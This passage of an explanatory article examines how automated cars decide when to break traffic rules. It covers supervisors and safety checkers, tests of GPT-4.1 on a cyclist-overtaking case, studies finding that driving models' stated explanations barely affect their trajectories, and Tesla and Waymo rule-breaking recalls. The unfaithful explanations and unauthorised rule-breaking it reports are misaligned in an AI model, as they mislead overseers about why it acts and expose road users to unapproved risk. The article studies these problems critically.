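The controller uses model predictive control to follow the path. At each time step, it predicts how different sequences of steering and acceleration, within set limits, would move the car over the next few steps. It selects the sequence with the lowest total penalty for departing from the path and for large or sudden inputs. It carries out only the beginning of that sequence, then updates the car's position and speed and repeats the calculation.

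The supervisor scores how well the car is serving the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver, using the exponential functions from the researchers' trajectory scoring. If any score falls below 0.7, the supervisor triggers replanning. The planner can then temporarily lower *w*₄, which allows the search to cross the line.

With the published constants, a score reaches 0.7 about 1.8 units past its threshold. The driver's score gets there after 1.8 seconds of close following beyond the 10 seconds the driver tolerates, and the policymaker's when the car is 1.8 metres over the centre line. The cyclist's score reaches 0.7 when the car is 1.8 metres inside the 8-metre safe distance, even without counting the time spent following.

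Suryana and colleagues simulated the cyclist case with and without the supervisor. Without it, the car stayed behind the bicycle, repeatedly slowing and speeding up, and reached its goal in 35 seconds. The policymaker's score remained at 1, but the driver's fell to zero and the cyclist's fell unevenly. With the supervisor, the car followed the bicycle for 11 seconds. At 11.5 seconds the driver's score triggered a new plan, and the car overtook and reached the goal after 18 seconds. All three scores then returned to 1.

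The supervisor therefore detected a problem and led to a different manoeuvre. But the simulation did not include a planner with a low *w*₄ from the start, which might have overtaken sooner without any supervisor. The comparison shows that relaxing the rule saves time, but not that human reasons are the best way to decide when to relax it.

The article also prints the cyclist's safety score with the wrong sign. For a car *d* metres from the cyclist, where *d* is less than 8, the printed formula amounts to

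e^(−0.2(*d* − 8)).

This value exceeds 1 and rises as the car gets closer to the cyclist. At 4 metres it is 2.23. In their companion scoring paper, Suryana and colleagues give the correct form, e^(−0.2(8 − *d*)), which yields 0.45 at the same distance. The simulation probably used it too, since the article reports that scores fell when the car was close to the cyclist.

A supervisor built with the misprinted formula would behave very differently. The correct formula triggers replanning as soon as the car follows the cyclist at 4 metres, but with the misprint, the high safety score would hide the cyclist's discomfort, and the cyclist's score would not fall below 0.7 until the car had followed at that distance for almost 11 seconds.

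Even with the correct formula, the supervisor should request another plan in the middle of every overtake, because the road is so narrow that even the widest pass takes the cyclist's score below 0.7. Suryana and colleagues mention that scores drop temporarily while the car passes, but not how the supervisor responds. A practical version would need a rule for when to finish a manoeuvre it has already started.

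### Where the alternatives come from

In this design, the same planner produces the alternative, using a lower penalty for breaking the rule. Suryana and colleagues leave the replanning strategy and the choice among alternatives outside the article's scope. The trigger indicates only that the car is serving somebody badly. If the cyclist's score fell because the car was too close, the simplest remedy would be to drop back, but the planner might still be allowed to cross the line.

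The companion paper adds a selection step, in which replanning produces four trajectories, three that overtake and one that stays behind, and the software picks the one with the highest total. Whatever the people's weights, the software could not have picked following at 13 metres, for example, because that trajectory was not among the four.

A supervisor can improve on a planner only by changing which trajectories the planner generates or how it ranks them. Lowering *w*₄ worked in the simulation because the planner could already find a path around the cyclist, but its cost function had ranked that path below others. It would not have worked with a planner like Vitelli and colleagues' fallback, which generates only trajectories aligned with the lane.

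Sometimes the planner has no better option, as when the car is behind the cyclist on a blind bend. The driver's score stays low, so the supervisor keeps triggering new plans, and the penalty for crossing may stay low too. An oncoming car that is still out of view adds nothing to the planner's cost for being close to obstacles. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds do not capture how drivers judge oncoming traffic or visibility in hilly terrain. The software should therefore lower the penalty only after a separate check confirms that the car can detect enough clear road.

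Another approach is to run several planners. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a design that chooses among separate driving systems and keeps a fallback trajectory in reserve. Its designers argue that more planners make it more likely that one will find a way round a danger, so the car doesn't have to use the fallback. But if every option carries a near-immediate, unreasonable risk, the design uses the fallback even when another trajectory would expose people to less risk.

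### Independent checkers in current vehicles

Several companies now combine a learned driving model with a separate safety checker. Waymo is the clearest example already on the road, and its cars have driven over 200 million miles fully autonomously. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an onboard validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that these errors have real consequences in a car. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since some of its competitors rely on a single end-to-end system.

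NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a similar pairing of its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. In a diagram from NVIDIA (2025), the controls receive either a validated plan from an end-to-end model or a fallback plan. According to NVIDIA, the version for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a conventional safety system in parallel with the end-to-end model. NVIDIA expected the US launch by the end of 2026. Because the CLA is only partly automated, its driver remains an additional check.

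Mobileye, which develops driving systems for carmakers, uses a design it calls Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The primary system generates a trajectory, the guardian checks whether it is valid, and the fallback supplies another if it is not. This is useful when a majority vote would not work, for instance when one system's trajectory turns left, another's turns right and a third's goes straight. In May 2026, the testing company TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach for vehicles that drive themselves under defined conditions.

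The benefit of this arrangement depends on how independent the parts are. If each fails with probability ε, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of the order of ε², according to a presentation by Mobileye. The combination fails only if at least two of the three parts are wrong, which has a probability of

3ε² − 2ε³.

If each part is independently wrong once in 100 cases, the combination is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. But if a common condition such as low sun makes all three miss the same cyclist once in 1,000 cases, the combination is wrong at least 10 times in 10,000.

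Independence also reduces the amount of data needed for testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out Mobileye's safety model, estimates that showing a rate of one dangerous sensing error in a billion would normally take about a billion examples, but only about 100,000 if developers can test independent subsystems separately. The paper distinguishes misses, where the sensing system treats a dangerous situation as safe, from ghosts, where it treats a safe one as dangerous. In the cyclist case, a miss could lead a checker to approve an overtake into an oncoming car, while a ghost could keep the car behind the bicycle unnecessarily.

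Waymo's validation layer may not be fully independent of the model that plans the trajectories. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the foundation model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If that model overlooks a cyclist, the error could affect both the plan and the check. Waymo does not say in these posts how much the validation layer relies on these signals, or how often it rejects a plan.

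These companies also separate fast checks from slower reasoning about context. Waymo uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. The model is too slow to control the car in real time, so it supplies hints to the driving software. Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that Mobileye is developing a comparable layer above its immediate driving decisions. In Narayanan's terms, explicit limits use serial coupling, while judgements about context use something closer to parallel coupling. An ethical reasoner that needed several seconds to assess the cyclist case could likewise advise the planner but could not approve every trajectory.

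None of the companies describes a check for the cyclist's unease or for how the car divides risk among road users. Adding one would take more than another independent system. Three independent systems can compensate for one another's mistakes about where the cyclist is, but if their developers give them all the same minimum passing gap and it is too small, all three will approve a pass that frightens the cyclist.

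## Testing whether a learned driving model responds to ethical reasons

If a safety checker's minimum passing gap is too small, an engineer can find the number and change it. An end-to-end model has no such number, so engineers have to infer what it responds to from how it drives.

Some driving models also generate text that explains their decisions, but the explanation may not give the actual cause. Suppose a car stays behind the cyclist and its software produces the sentence "Following because the centre line is solid". This may be true, or the model may have learned to follow cyclists on all narrow roads and separately learned that people mention the line when they describe such scenes. On this road, its driving and its explanation would be the same in either case. To find out which is true, someone has to change the scene, for instance by replacing the solid line with a dashed one, and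 check whether the car now passes.

### Explicit goals and learned behaviour

*Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024) compares symbolic AI with deep learning. Symbolic AI represents facts and rules explicitly, for example as a graph that links a solid line to a ban on crossing it. People can read and revise an ethical goal in this form, and a regulator can take responsibility for it while developers work on driving skill. Deep learning stores what it learns in a neural network's parameters. Removing the influence of bad examples is difficult because training merges them with all the others. For example, if some of the recorded drivers passed cyclists too closely, developers can't simply delete that habit from the network.

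Symbolic systems are poor at recognising objects in images, and experts have to write and maintain the rules. Gros and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid in which neural networks recognise objects and predict their movements, and a symbolic layer plans the path using an explicit ethical goal function.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network also needs an explicit goal during training, such as a formula that measures its errors. Developers can read that formula even though they can't read what the network learned from it. The hybrid also depends on learned perception and would inherit its errors. The paper's main example of a learned driving system, GAIA-1 from the company Wayve, is a poor fit because, by the paper's description, it predicts and generates video.

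### Learned models already on the road

The largest commercial systems now rely on learned driving models. In its *Article 39* safety dashboard, which supports its request for European approval, Tesla describes a neural network that imitates good human driving. Tesla argues that this makes the system "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". The product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is only partly automated. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active subscriptions and lists six US cities where the company was introducing robotaxis without human supervision.

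Waymo has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows its main model producing both driving actions and rationales, but doesn't establish whether the actions depend on the rationales. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo trains this model end to end. That is compatible with Waymo's criticism of "pure" end-to-end systems, because Waymo adds a separate safety checker. Axios names Wayve and Waabi as other developers of end-to-end systems.

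### The cyclist case as a prompt

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model human reasons changes its decision about the cyclist. They used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a vision-language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. These models can recommend a manoeuvre but don't produce a trajectory.

Each prompt contained a driver's view of a simulated road and a description of the situation. The cyclist was riding at 13 km/h, and the car had been following 10 metres behind for 24 seconds. The researchers chose this duration because earlier studies suggested that cyclists become uncomfortable after about 10 seconds and drivers impatient after about 15. The model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind, and explain its choice.

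Some prompts included a policy based on the thirteen considerations from the expert interviews. Avoiding physical harm always came first, and the model had to weigh the others against each other. Some prompts also told the model to reason step by step, or to examine the benefits and risks of each option in separate branches. Because the answers vary randomly, the researchers ran each combination 30 times. The table shows how often each model recommended overtaking when the road was otherwise empty.

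| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Reasons | 20 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Reasons, step by step | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Reasons, in branches | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Without the reasons, the models always recommended staying behind, even when told to reason step by step or in branches. Suryana and colleagues counted overtaking as the right answer because most of the experts who gave an opinion favoured it.

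The largest model was then tested in three traffic situations, with explanations either unlimited in length or limited to a few sentences. In the second situation, the car would meet an oncoming vehicle in 8.5 seconds.

| Traffic | Step by step, unlimited | Step by step, short | In branches, unlimited | In branches, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other vehicles | 50% | 97% | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 30% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
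| Vehicle behind | 17% | 10% | 40% | 3% |

The top row repeats the empty-road test, in which both prompts had scored 30 out of 30. The article is inconsistent about whether that earlier test used unlimited or short explanations. Short ones seem more likely, since they gave 29 out of 30 in the repeat. If so, the perfect score depended on explanation length as well as on the reasons.

### What changed the recommendation

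The researchers chose the branching prompt for a larger experiment with the oncoming vehicle. They varied the time before the car would meet that vehicle, whether another vehicle was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had been following, and the length of the explanation. This gave 120 combinations and 3,600 runs.

They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability *p* of a recommendation to overtake:

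ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.953 + 3.015*T* + 1.330*B* − 0.872*U* − 0.049*F* − 4.184*L*.

*T* runs from 0 when the oncoming vehicle is 1.7 seconds away to 1 when it is 8.5 seconds away. *F* runs from 0 for 12 seconds of following to 1 for 24 seconds. *B*, *U* and *L* are 1 if there is a vehicle behind, an urgent passenger or a limit on the explanation, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The article gives the probabilities for 1.7 seconds, and the same formula gives those for 8.5 seconds.

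| Change from the baseline | Oncoming vehicle 1.7 s away | Oncoming vehicle 8.5 s away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 74.3% |
| Vehicle behind | 34.9% | 91.6% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% | 54.7% |
| Following for 24 seconds instead of 12 | 11.9% | 73.4% |
| Short explanation | 0.2% | 4.2% |

The 1.7-second column probably overstates how often the model recommended unsafe overtaking. The observed overtaking rates at 1.7 seconds were close to zero, so the 34.9% for a vehicle behind comes largely from the shape of the formula. In general, the model recommended overtaking more often when more time was available, as a model that responds to safety should.

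Suryana and colleagues found it surprising that a passenger being in a hurry made overtaking less likely. But under their stricter guideline, the passenger's convenience alone doesn't justify breaking the law, so a model that followed this guideline might respond to a vehicle behind but not to the hurry. Treating the hurry as a reason to wait is harder to justify. The time spent following the cyclist had no detectable effect on overtaking, although it affects both the passenger's delay and the cyclist's discomfort.

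The vehicle behind increased overtaking when there was an oncoming vehicle, but reduced it when the opposite lane was empty. With the branching prompt, overtaking in the empty-lane case fell from 77% to 40% with explanations of unlimited length, and from 97% to 3% with short ones. If holding up another driver is a reason to overtake when a vehicle is coming the other way, it should also be a reason when the lane is clear.

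Explanation length had an even larger effect than the time before meeting the oncoming vehicle. This is a serious failure of the tracking condition, since the permitted number of sentences is irrelevant to whether the car should pass a cyclist. A longer explanation may help the model work through the problem, but then its decision depends on a setting that a developer might change just to save time.

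### How much the experiment establishes

The experts judged a case where the opposite lane was empty, so their judgment can't serve as a benchmark for the case with an oncoming vehicle. Suryana and colleagues nevertheless treated the branching prompt's 93% overtaking rate in the oncoming-vehicle case as strong agreement with the experts. This helped that prompt rank above the step-by-step prompt, which scored 30%. Overtaking with 8.5 seconds to spare may be safe, since human drivers in a study they cite passed cyclists with an average of 3.3 seconds left before meeting an oncoming vehicle. But nobody asked the experts whether they would recommend breaking the law when a vehicle was oncoming.

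Even on the empty road, agreement is weak evidence of good judgement. The researchers chose the model and prompt that most often gave the answer they wanted, so the high score partly reflects that choice. Also, the one lawyer among the experts would have considered the original score of 0 out of 30 perfect.

The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so adding the policy clearly changed the recommendations, but it is less clear how. Suryana and colleagues added all thirteen considerations at once, so the model may have weighed the cyclist's discomfort against the law, or it may have treated the policy as general permission to break rules. They could test which happened by adding one consideration at a time, or by adding an equally long policy unrelated to overtaking. They accept that their method doesn't show whether the model uses the reasons internally.

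The explanations don't settle this either. All 360 explanations from the three traffic situations included a statement that crossing the line was illegal, even those that recommended crossing it. That statement therefore can't by itself explain why the model chose one manoeuvre over the other.

Thirty runs also leave considerable uncertainty about how often the model would recommend overtaking. A model that recommended it 9% of the time would still have about a 1 in 17 chance of never recommending it in 30 runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a dangerous recommendation occurs less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs, all free of such recommendations.

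The delay is also a practical problem. Short answers took about 4 to 6 seconds, and answers with no length limit took about 17 to 20. The unlimited answers averaged 19.6 seconds with the branching prompt and an oncoming vehicle, so a vehicle 8.5 seconds away would probably have passed before the recommendation arrived. When the researchers connected the model to a simulated car, they used short explanations and had the car follow at the cyclist's speed while it waited for an answer. The car overtook when the lane was empty and stayed behind when a vehicle was coming.

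The GPT-4.1 models are now several generations old. GPT-5.2 was already available when the researchers wrote the article, but they left it out because of cost and limited access. A newer general-purpose model might weigh the reasons more consistently, but that would not show that the model driving a car does too.

### Do driving models act on their own explanations?

Newer experiments have tested vision-language-action models, which generate both text and a trajectory. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. Some models produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual information, without making the trajectory depend on the text (*Beyond Textual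 Chain-of-Thought*, 2026).

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether four models' explanations affect their driving by editing the explanations before the models generated trajectories. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" while keeping the images the same. They measured how far each edit moved the trajectory and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. They also blanked the camera images for comparison.

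Changing the decision in the text moved the trajectory of Alpamayo-1.5, a version of NVIDIA's driving model, by an average of 0.64 metres, compared with 3.28 metres for blanking the cameras. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler usually had a larger effect than changing its meaning. These models seem to depend more on the presence of text in that position than on its content.

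Manalu and colleagues conclude that the explanations are only weakly connected to the driving. The comparison with blank cameras may make the connection look weaker than it is for Alpamayo-1.5, because a car that obeyed an instruction to nudge right instead of left might need to move only a metre or so. But they also checked unedited explanations, and in the 155 scenes where Alpamayo-1.5's text specified left or right, its trajectory ended on that side only 71 times, about what chance would produce. Bends in the road may partly explain this, since a car that nudges right on a left-hand bend can still end up further left.

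AutoVLA's trajectory matched the direction stated in its explanation in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. But editing the explanation had little effect on the trajectory, so the agreement doesn't show that the explanation determined the trajectory. Both may follow the navigation instruction the model receives. An assessor who only compared AutoVLA's explanations with its driving would probably trust the explanations too much.

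*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify what affects a car's behaviour. In one example, a green light is the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian beside the road could become a reason to stop, and a parked car is irrelevant. The study tested ten driving models and three general-purpose models on 7,285 questions about such relationships. A general-purpose model scored highest, at 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, although the benchmark counted answers in an unreadable format as wrong, which may explain some of the scores below chance.

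Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions barely correlated with how closely the predicted trajectories matched recorded driving (*r* = −0.1). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory explanations, and its trajectory didn't change. That test used only one scene, so Manalu and colleagues' finding of a limited effect across many scenes is better evidence.

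Training may strengthen the connection between a model's explanations and its driving. Foutter and colleagues tested Alpamayo on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning and found that its trajectories often improved even when its explanations did not. They then trained a model with an additional reward for consistency between the scene, the explanation and the manoeuvre. When they edited unusual scenes to change what the car should do, this model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading existing model. They note that consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation but does not guarantee one, because a model could learn to give a consistent account of a decision it reached in another way.

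### Changing the reason and watching the car

CARE-Drive varied ethically relevant facts but used models that don't drive. Newer experiments mainly tested how driving models respond to ordinary traffic events, such as a truck blocking the lane. A test of ethical reasons could give a driving model the cyclist scene, change one fact at a time, and measure the trajectory. The expected responses below assume the opposite lane is clear unless stated otherwise.

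| Change to the scene | Expected response |
|---|---|
| The solid line becomes dashed | The car is more willing to overtake |
| An oncoming vehicle gets closer | The car becomes less willing to overtake |
| A queue forms behind the car | The car is no less willing to overtake |
| The cyclist begins to wobble | The car drops back or leaves more room |
| The cyclist's jacket changes from blue to green, equally visible | The trajectory stays the same |

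Such a test doesn't need the model's explanation, so it also works for models that produce no text. It can show which facts affect the driving and whether they change it in the right direction. Deciding how large the effects should be is harder. A car that overtakes slightly more often across a dashed line than a solid one is responding to the law, but it may give the law far too little weight.

The edited scenes also have to differ only in the intended way. If solid lines in the training data occur mostly on bends, a model may treat the line as a sign of poor visibility. It would then wait at solid lines and pass at dashed ones, as the table requires, without responding to the legal prohibition. Testers would need straight roads with solid lines and bends with dashed ones to separate the effect of the prohibition from that of poor visibility.

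## Deciding when a vehicle may break a traffic rule, and who may permit it

Tests like these can measure how strongly a car responds to a solid line, but somebody still has to decide whether the car should ever cross one. Most of the experts who volunteered an opinion to Suryana and colleagues wanted the car to cross the line and pass the cyclist. Engineers can program a car to do this, for example by having the planner relax its lowest-ranked rule when no trajectory satisfies every rule. But traffic rules apply to everyone on the road, and engineers have no obvious authority to suspend them.

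### Where strict obedience seems worse

In 2018 the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, asked whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement or exceed the speed limit. It received 178 responses, some from carmakers, police forces, charities and private individuals. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) reviewed the published responses in *Ethics of automated vehicles*.

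On a narrow street, a car may be able to let an ambulance through only by putting two wheels on the pavement. British law makes driving on a footpath an offence, except to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. Courts have rarely ruled on what that exception covers, and the Highway Code advises drivers not to mount the kerb even for emergency vehicles. A small majority of respondents would still let automated vehicles do this at low speed. Most would accept mounting the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, but only about a third would accept it to keep traffic moving. A minority opposed it in every case, because children and people with impaired sight or hearing might not get out of the way.

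Respondents also disagreed about whether a car should exceed the speed limit to match traffic. Some argued that a car keeping to the limit in faster traffic frustrates other drivers and provokes dangerous overtaking. Others feared that any tolerance would become the new limit. MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018) describes a British police tolerance of 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. With the response time and braking used in the crosswalk example, if a car travelling at 30 mph could just stop before reaching a pedestrian, one travelling at 35 mph would hit the pedestrian at about 20 mph. Matching faster traffic may therefore protect people in nearby cars but put pedestrians at greater risk.

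A car that treats lane boundaries as hard limits gets stuck behind an obstacle such as a double-parked van, as in Gerdes and Thornton's simulation. The law may already contain an exception for such cases. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) cite a Texas case about the duty to stay in a single lane "as nearly as practical". The court held that drivers commit no offence if they prudently deviate to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. Britain has a similar exception for overtaking slow cyclists, but the cyclist in the main example rides too fast for it to apply.

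### A goal function set by legislators

Reed and colleagues argue that developers can't simply load existing traffic rules into a car, because lawmakers wrote them for people who use judgement. Drivers must show "due care" and "reasonable consideration", and may go through a red light to make way for a fire engine. Police also use judgement, and ignore or never notice most small lapses. An automated vehicle records its speed and position, so the authorities could identify every lapse and would have to decide whether to prosecute them all.

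Reed and colleagues argue that writing new rules only for automated vehicles would not solve the problem either, because nobody can list every combination of traffic, weather and road conditions in advance. The Law Commission's respondents could not agree even about kerbs and speed limits. Reed and colleagues also don't think a car could learn the answers from examples, because collisions are rare in the data and a network that copied good behaviour would not have learned the reasons for it.

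Reed and colleagues propose an ethical goal function, a formula that scores the car's possible actions according to what society values. The car would choose the action with the highest score. For instance, it would decide whether to speed up while finishing an overtake based on the collision risk at each speed, the road, the weather and the other people nearby. Safety would be the main aim, but manufacturers could offer a comfortable or a sporty ride within the function's limits. The researchers see a serious problem with using the function only in emergencies, because somebody would have to define an emergency in advance.

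Legislators would set the function after public consultation, since they answer to voters. An international body would create a common framework, and each country would fill in its own values and revise them as it gained evidence. A car crossing a border would switch to the local function, which its owner could not alter. Reed and colleagues therefore reject the "ethical knob", a proposed control that would let passengers choose how much the car favours them over other people.

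Reed and colleagues say clearly who should decide, but give much less guidance on what to decide. They do not write out a function. To produce one, the public would have to agree on how much risk to a pedestrian is acceptable to let an ambulance through. That seems at least as hard as agreeing on a rule about kerbs, and disagreement about such rules is one of the reasons Reed and colleagues want a function.

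A parliament could also approve a formula without realising what it would make cars do. In Suryana and colleagues' scoring method, counting a metre over the line the same as a second of waiting helped an illegal pass score highest. Reed and colleagues suggest letting people explore proposed formulas in simulation before legislators enact them. Simulation would expose some mistakes, but only in the situations it includes.

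### Exceptions modelled on the necessity defence

D'Amato and colleagues, including Gerdes, think US law already provides enough guidance. According to Stanford HAI, their project grew out of the question of whether Ford's policy of always following the law should apply to automated driving. Their answer relies on the necessity defence, in which someone admits breaking the law but argues that they had no reasonable alternative. In Florida, the defendant must have faced a real and imminent threat of significant harm that they did not intentionally cause, and had no other reasonable way to avoid that harm. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm caused.

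From this they derive four principles, numbered 0, 1, 2A and 2B:

- **Principle 0:** The car owes a duty of care to each road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1:** The car may set aside a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, if no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying would cause greater harm, and nobody else's duty of care is breached.
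- **Principle 2A:** Otherwise, the car obeys explicit traffic rules.
- **Principle 2B:** Where a rule requires judgement, the car chooses manoeuvres that help it or others to keep moving, without unreasonable risk.

To apply these principles, the planner keeps a minimum distance from each road user, which depends on factors such as speed, road surface and the type of road user. D'Amato and colleagues call this the duty of care envelope. They define an imminent collision by a much smaller collision envelope, close to zero. When the planner predicts an imminent collision, it first looks for a lawful trajectory that avoids the collision and keeps the minimum distance from everyone. If there is none, it drops the minimum distance for the person or object causing the danger but still obeys the law.

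The vehicle considers breaking a traffic rule only if that fails, and the planned trajectory must return it to lawful driving or a safe state by its end. If no such trajectory exists, the vehicle brakes and steers as hard as it can to lessen the collision, without endangering anyone else.

In their example, a pedestrian suddenly steps into a road with a double yellow line. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If another car is coming, it stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even if it will hit the pedestrian.

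This avoids weighing one person's life against another's, but the planner might hit the pedestrian rather than enter the oncoming driver's envelope, even if the cars would only have passed slightly too closely and everyone would probably have escaped unhurt. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that an overly large envelope removes useful options and that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome. They consider this acceptable because the car never draws someone new into a crash.

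No collision is imminent while the car is behind the cyclist, and the double line is explicit, so under principle 2A the car must stay there however long the delay. D'Amato and colleagues advise developers to discuss a rule with regulators if they think it restricts mobility without improving safety.

Some traffic codes let drivers cross the line to avoid an "obstruction". Under Principle 2B, D'Amato and colleagues would let developers count a double-parked vehicle as one. A developer might argue that a slow cyclist is an obstruction too. This would change the car's behaviour as much as an openly declared exception, so such interpretations need the same scrutiny.

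### The case for obeying anyway

Other road users need to be able to predict what a car will do. If they expect automated vehicles to stop at every red light, an exception that meets the planner's criteria may still surprise a pedestrian already crossing. But following the rules can also surprise other drivers. Reed and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suggested that their stopping behaviour at intersections contributed.

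Equal treatment under the law is another reason for caution. If a company's cars could cross a solid line whenever its software allowed it, its passengers would have a privilege that other drivers lack. Some of the Law Commission's respondents defended holding automated vehicles to the exact speed limit, even though police tolerate a little speeding by humans. They said this tolerance exists because of inaccurate speedometers and brief inattention, which are poor excuses for a car that measures its speed continuously.

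A manufacturer's exception to a traffic rule, like its choice of speed at crosswalks, applies across its whole fleet. If the exception causes one serious crash in every ten million uses, a fleet that uses it 100,000 times a day will cause one every 100 days on average. Competition could make this worse, since a manufacturer whose cars arrive sooner by breaking a rule puts pressure on its rivals to do the same.

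Cars that obey the traffic code also give the public more control. D'Amato and colleagues point out that a change in the code would directly change how these cars drive, whereas human drivers may ignore it. These are strong reasons not to let manufacturers grant themselves exceptions, but much weaker reasons to oppose an exception that lawmakers have published and that applies to everyone, such as the British one for overtaking slow cyclists.

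### Tesla's rolling stop

Some Tesla cars once had a setting that let them roll through all-way stops, where traffic from every direction has to stop, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla released the software on 20 October 2020 for partly automated cars running a test version of Full Self-Driving, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

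The software allowed a rolling stop only under these conditions:

- The driver had enabled the function.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise the car came to a complete stop. According to Insurance Journal (2022), drivers opted in through a mode called "Assertive", and the function appeared to violate state laws that require a full stop.

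Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022, decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 vehicles, and filed the report a week later. It planned to disable the function through a wireless update starting in early February. It knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the function.

The exception had precise conditions and a low maximum speed. A car travelling at 5.6 mph stops in less than 2 metres if it responds within half a second and brakes hard. But the conditions depended on what the car detected, so it could roll through if it had missed a cyclist. The driver had to agree to the function, but the pedestrians and cyclists it put at risk had no say. The report contains no comparison of the risks with and without a full stop, and no mention of anyone outside Tesla approving the function before its release.

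States write traffic law, while NHTSA deals with vehicle safety, so the recall report describes the problem as a possible increase in collision risk and does not mention stop-sign laws. The recall therefore did not directly settle whether a car may roll through a stop sign. The function would have violated D'Amato and colleagues' principles, because the law was explicit and no collision was imminent.

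Tesla filed another recall report on 15 February 2023, covering 362,758 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, 2023). This time NHTSA objected that the software could let cars exceed speed limits or cross intersections in an "unlawful or unpredictable manner" (Michigan Public, 2023).

Tesla's newer software learns from human drivers, many of whom roll through stop signs, so it could learn to do the same without anyone listing the conditions for when it may. A regulator would then have to test the car to discover this exception.

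### Robotaxis at the edge of a rule

A robotaxi has no driver who can refuse an exception to a traffic rule or correct a mistake. In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed its buses 19 times that school year, sometimes after Waymo updated its software. Waymo then recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles.

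It is reasonable to drive around a double-parked van, but illegal and dangerous to drive around a school bus letting children off. An exception for obstructions therefore depends on the car recognising when the exception doesn't apply. If the car can't see enough to rule out a school bus, it should wait.

Also that September, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after it made an illegal U-turn, but there was no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a California law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. Before that, having no driver gave robotaxis an advantage over human drivers that was unrelated to safety.

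Emergencies also raise the question of who may override a car's normal behaviour. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) notes that in July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Tsipursky argues that these standards should cover cases where emergency directions conflict with ordinary rules. Remote staff who help a stuck car should have defined powers, and regulators should know how the company logs their actions and how quickly it can withdraw their authority.

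### What the official texts leave open

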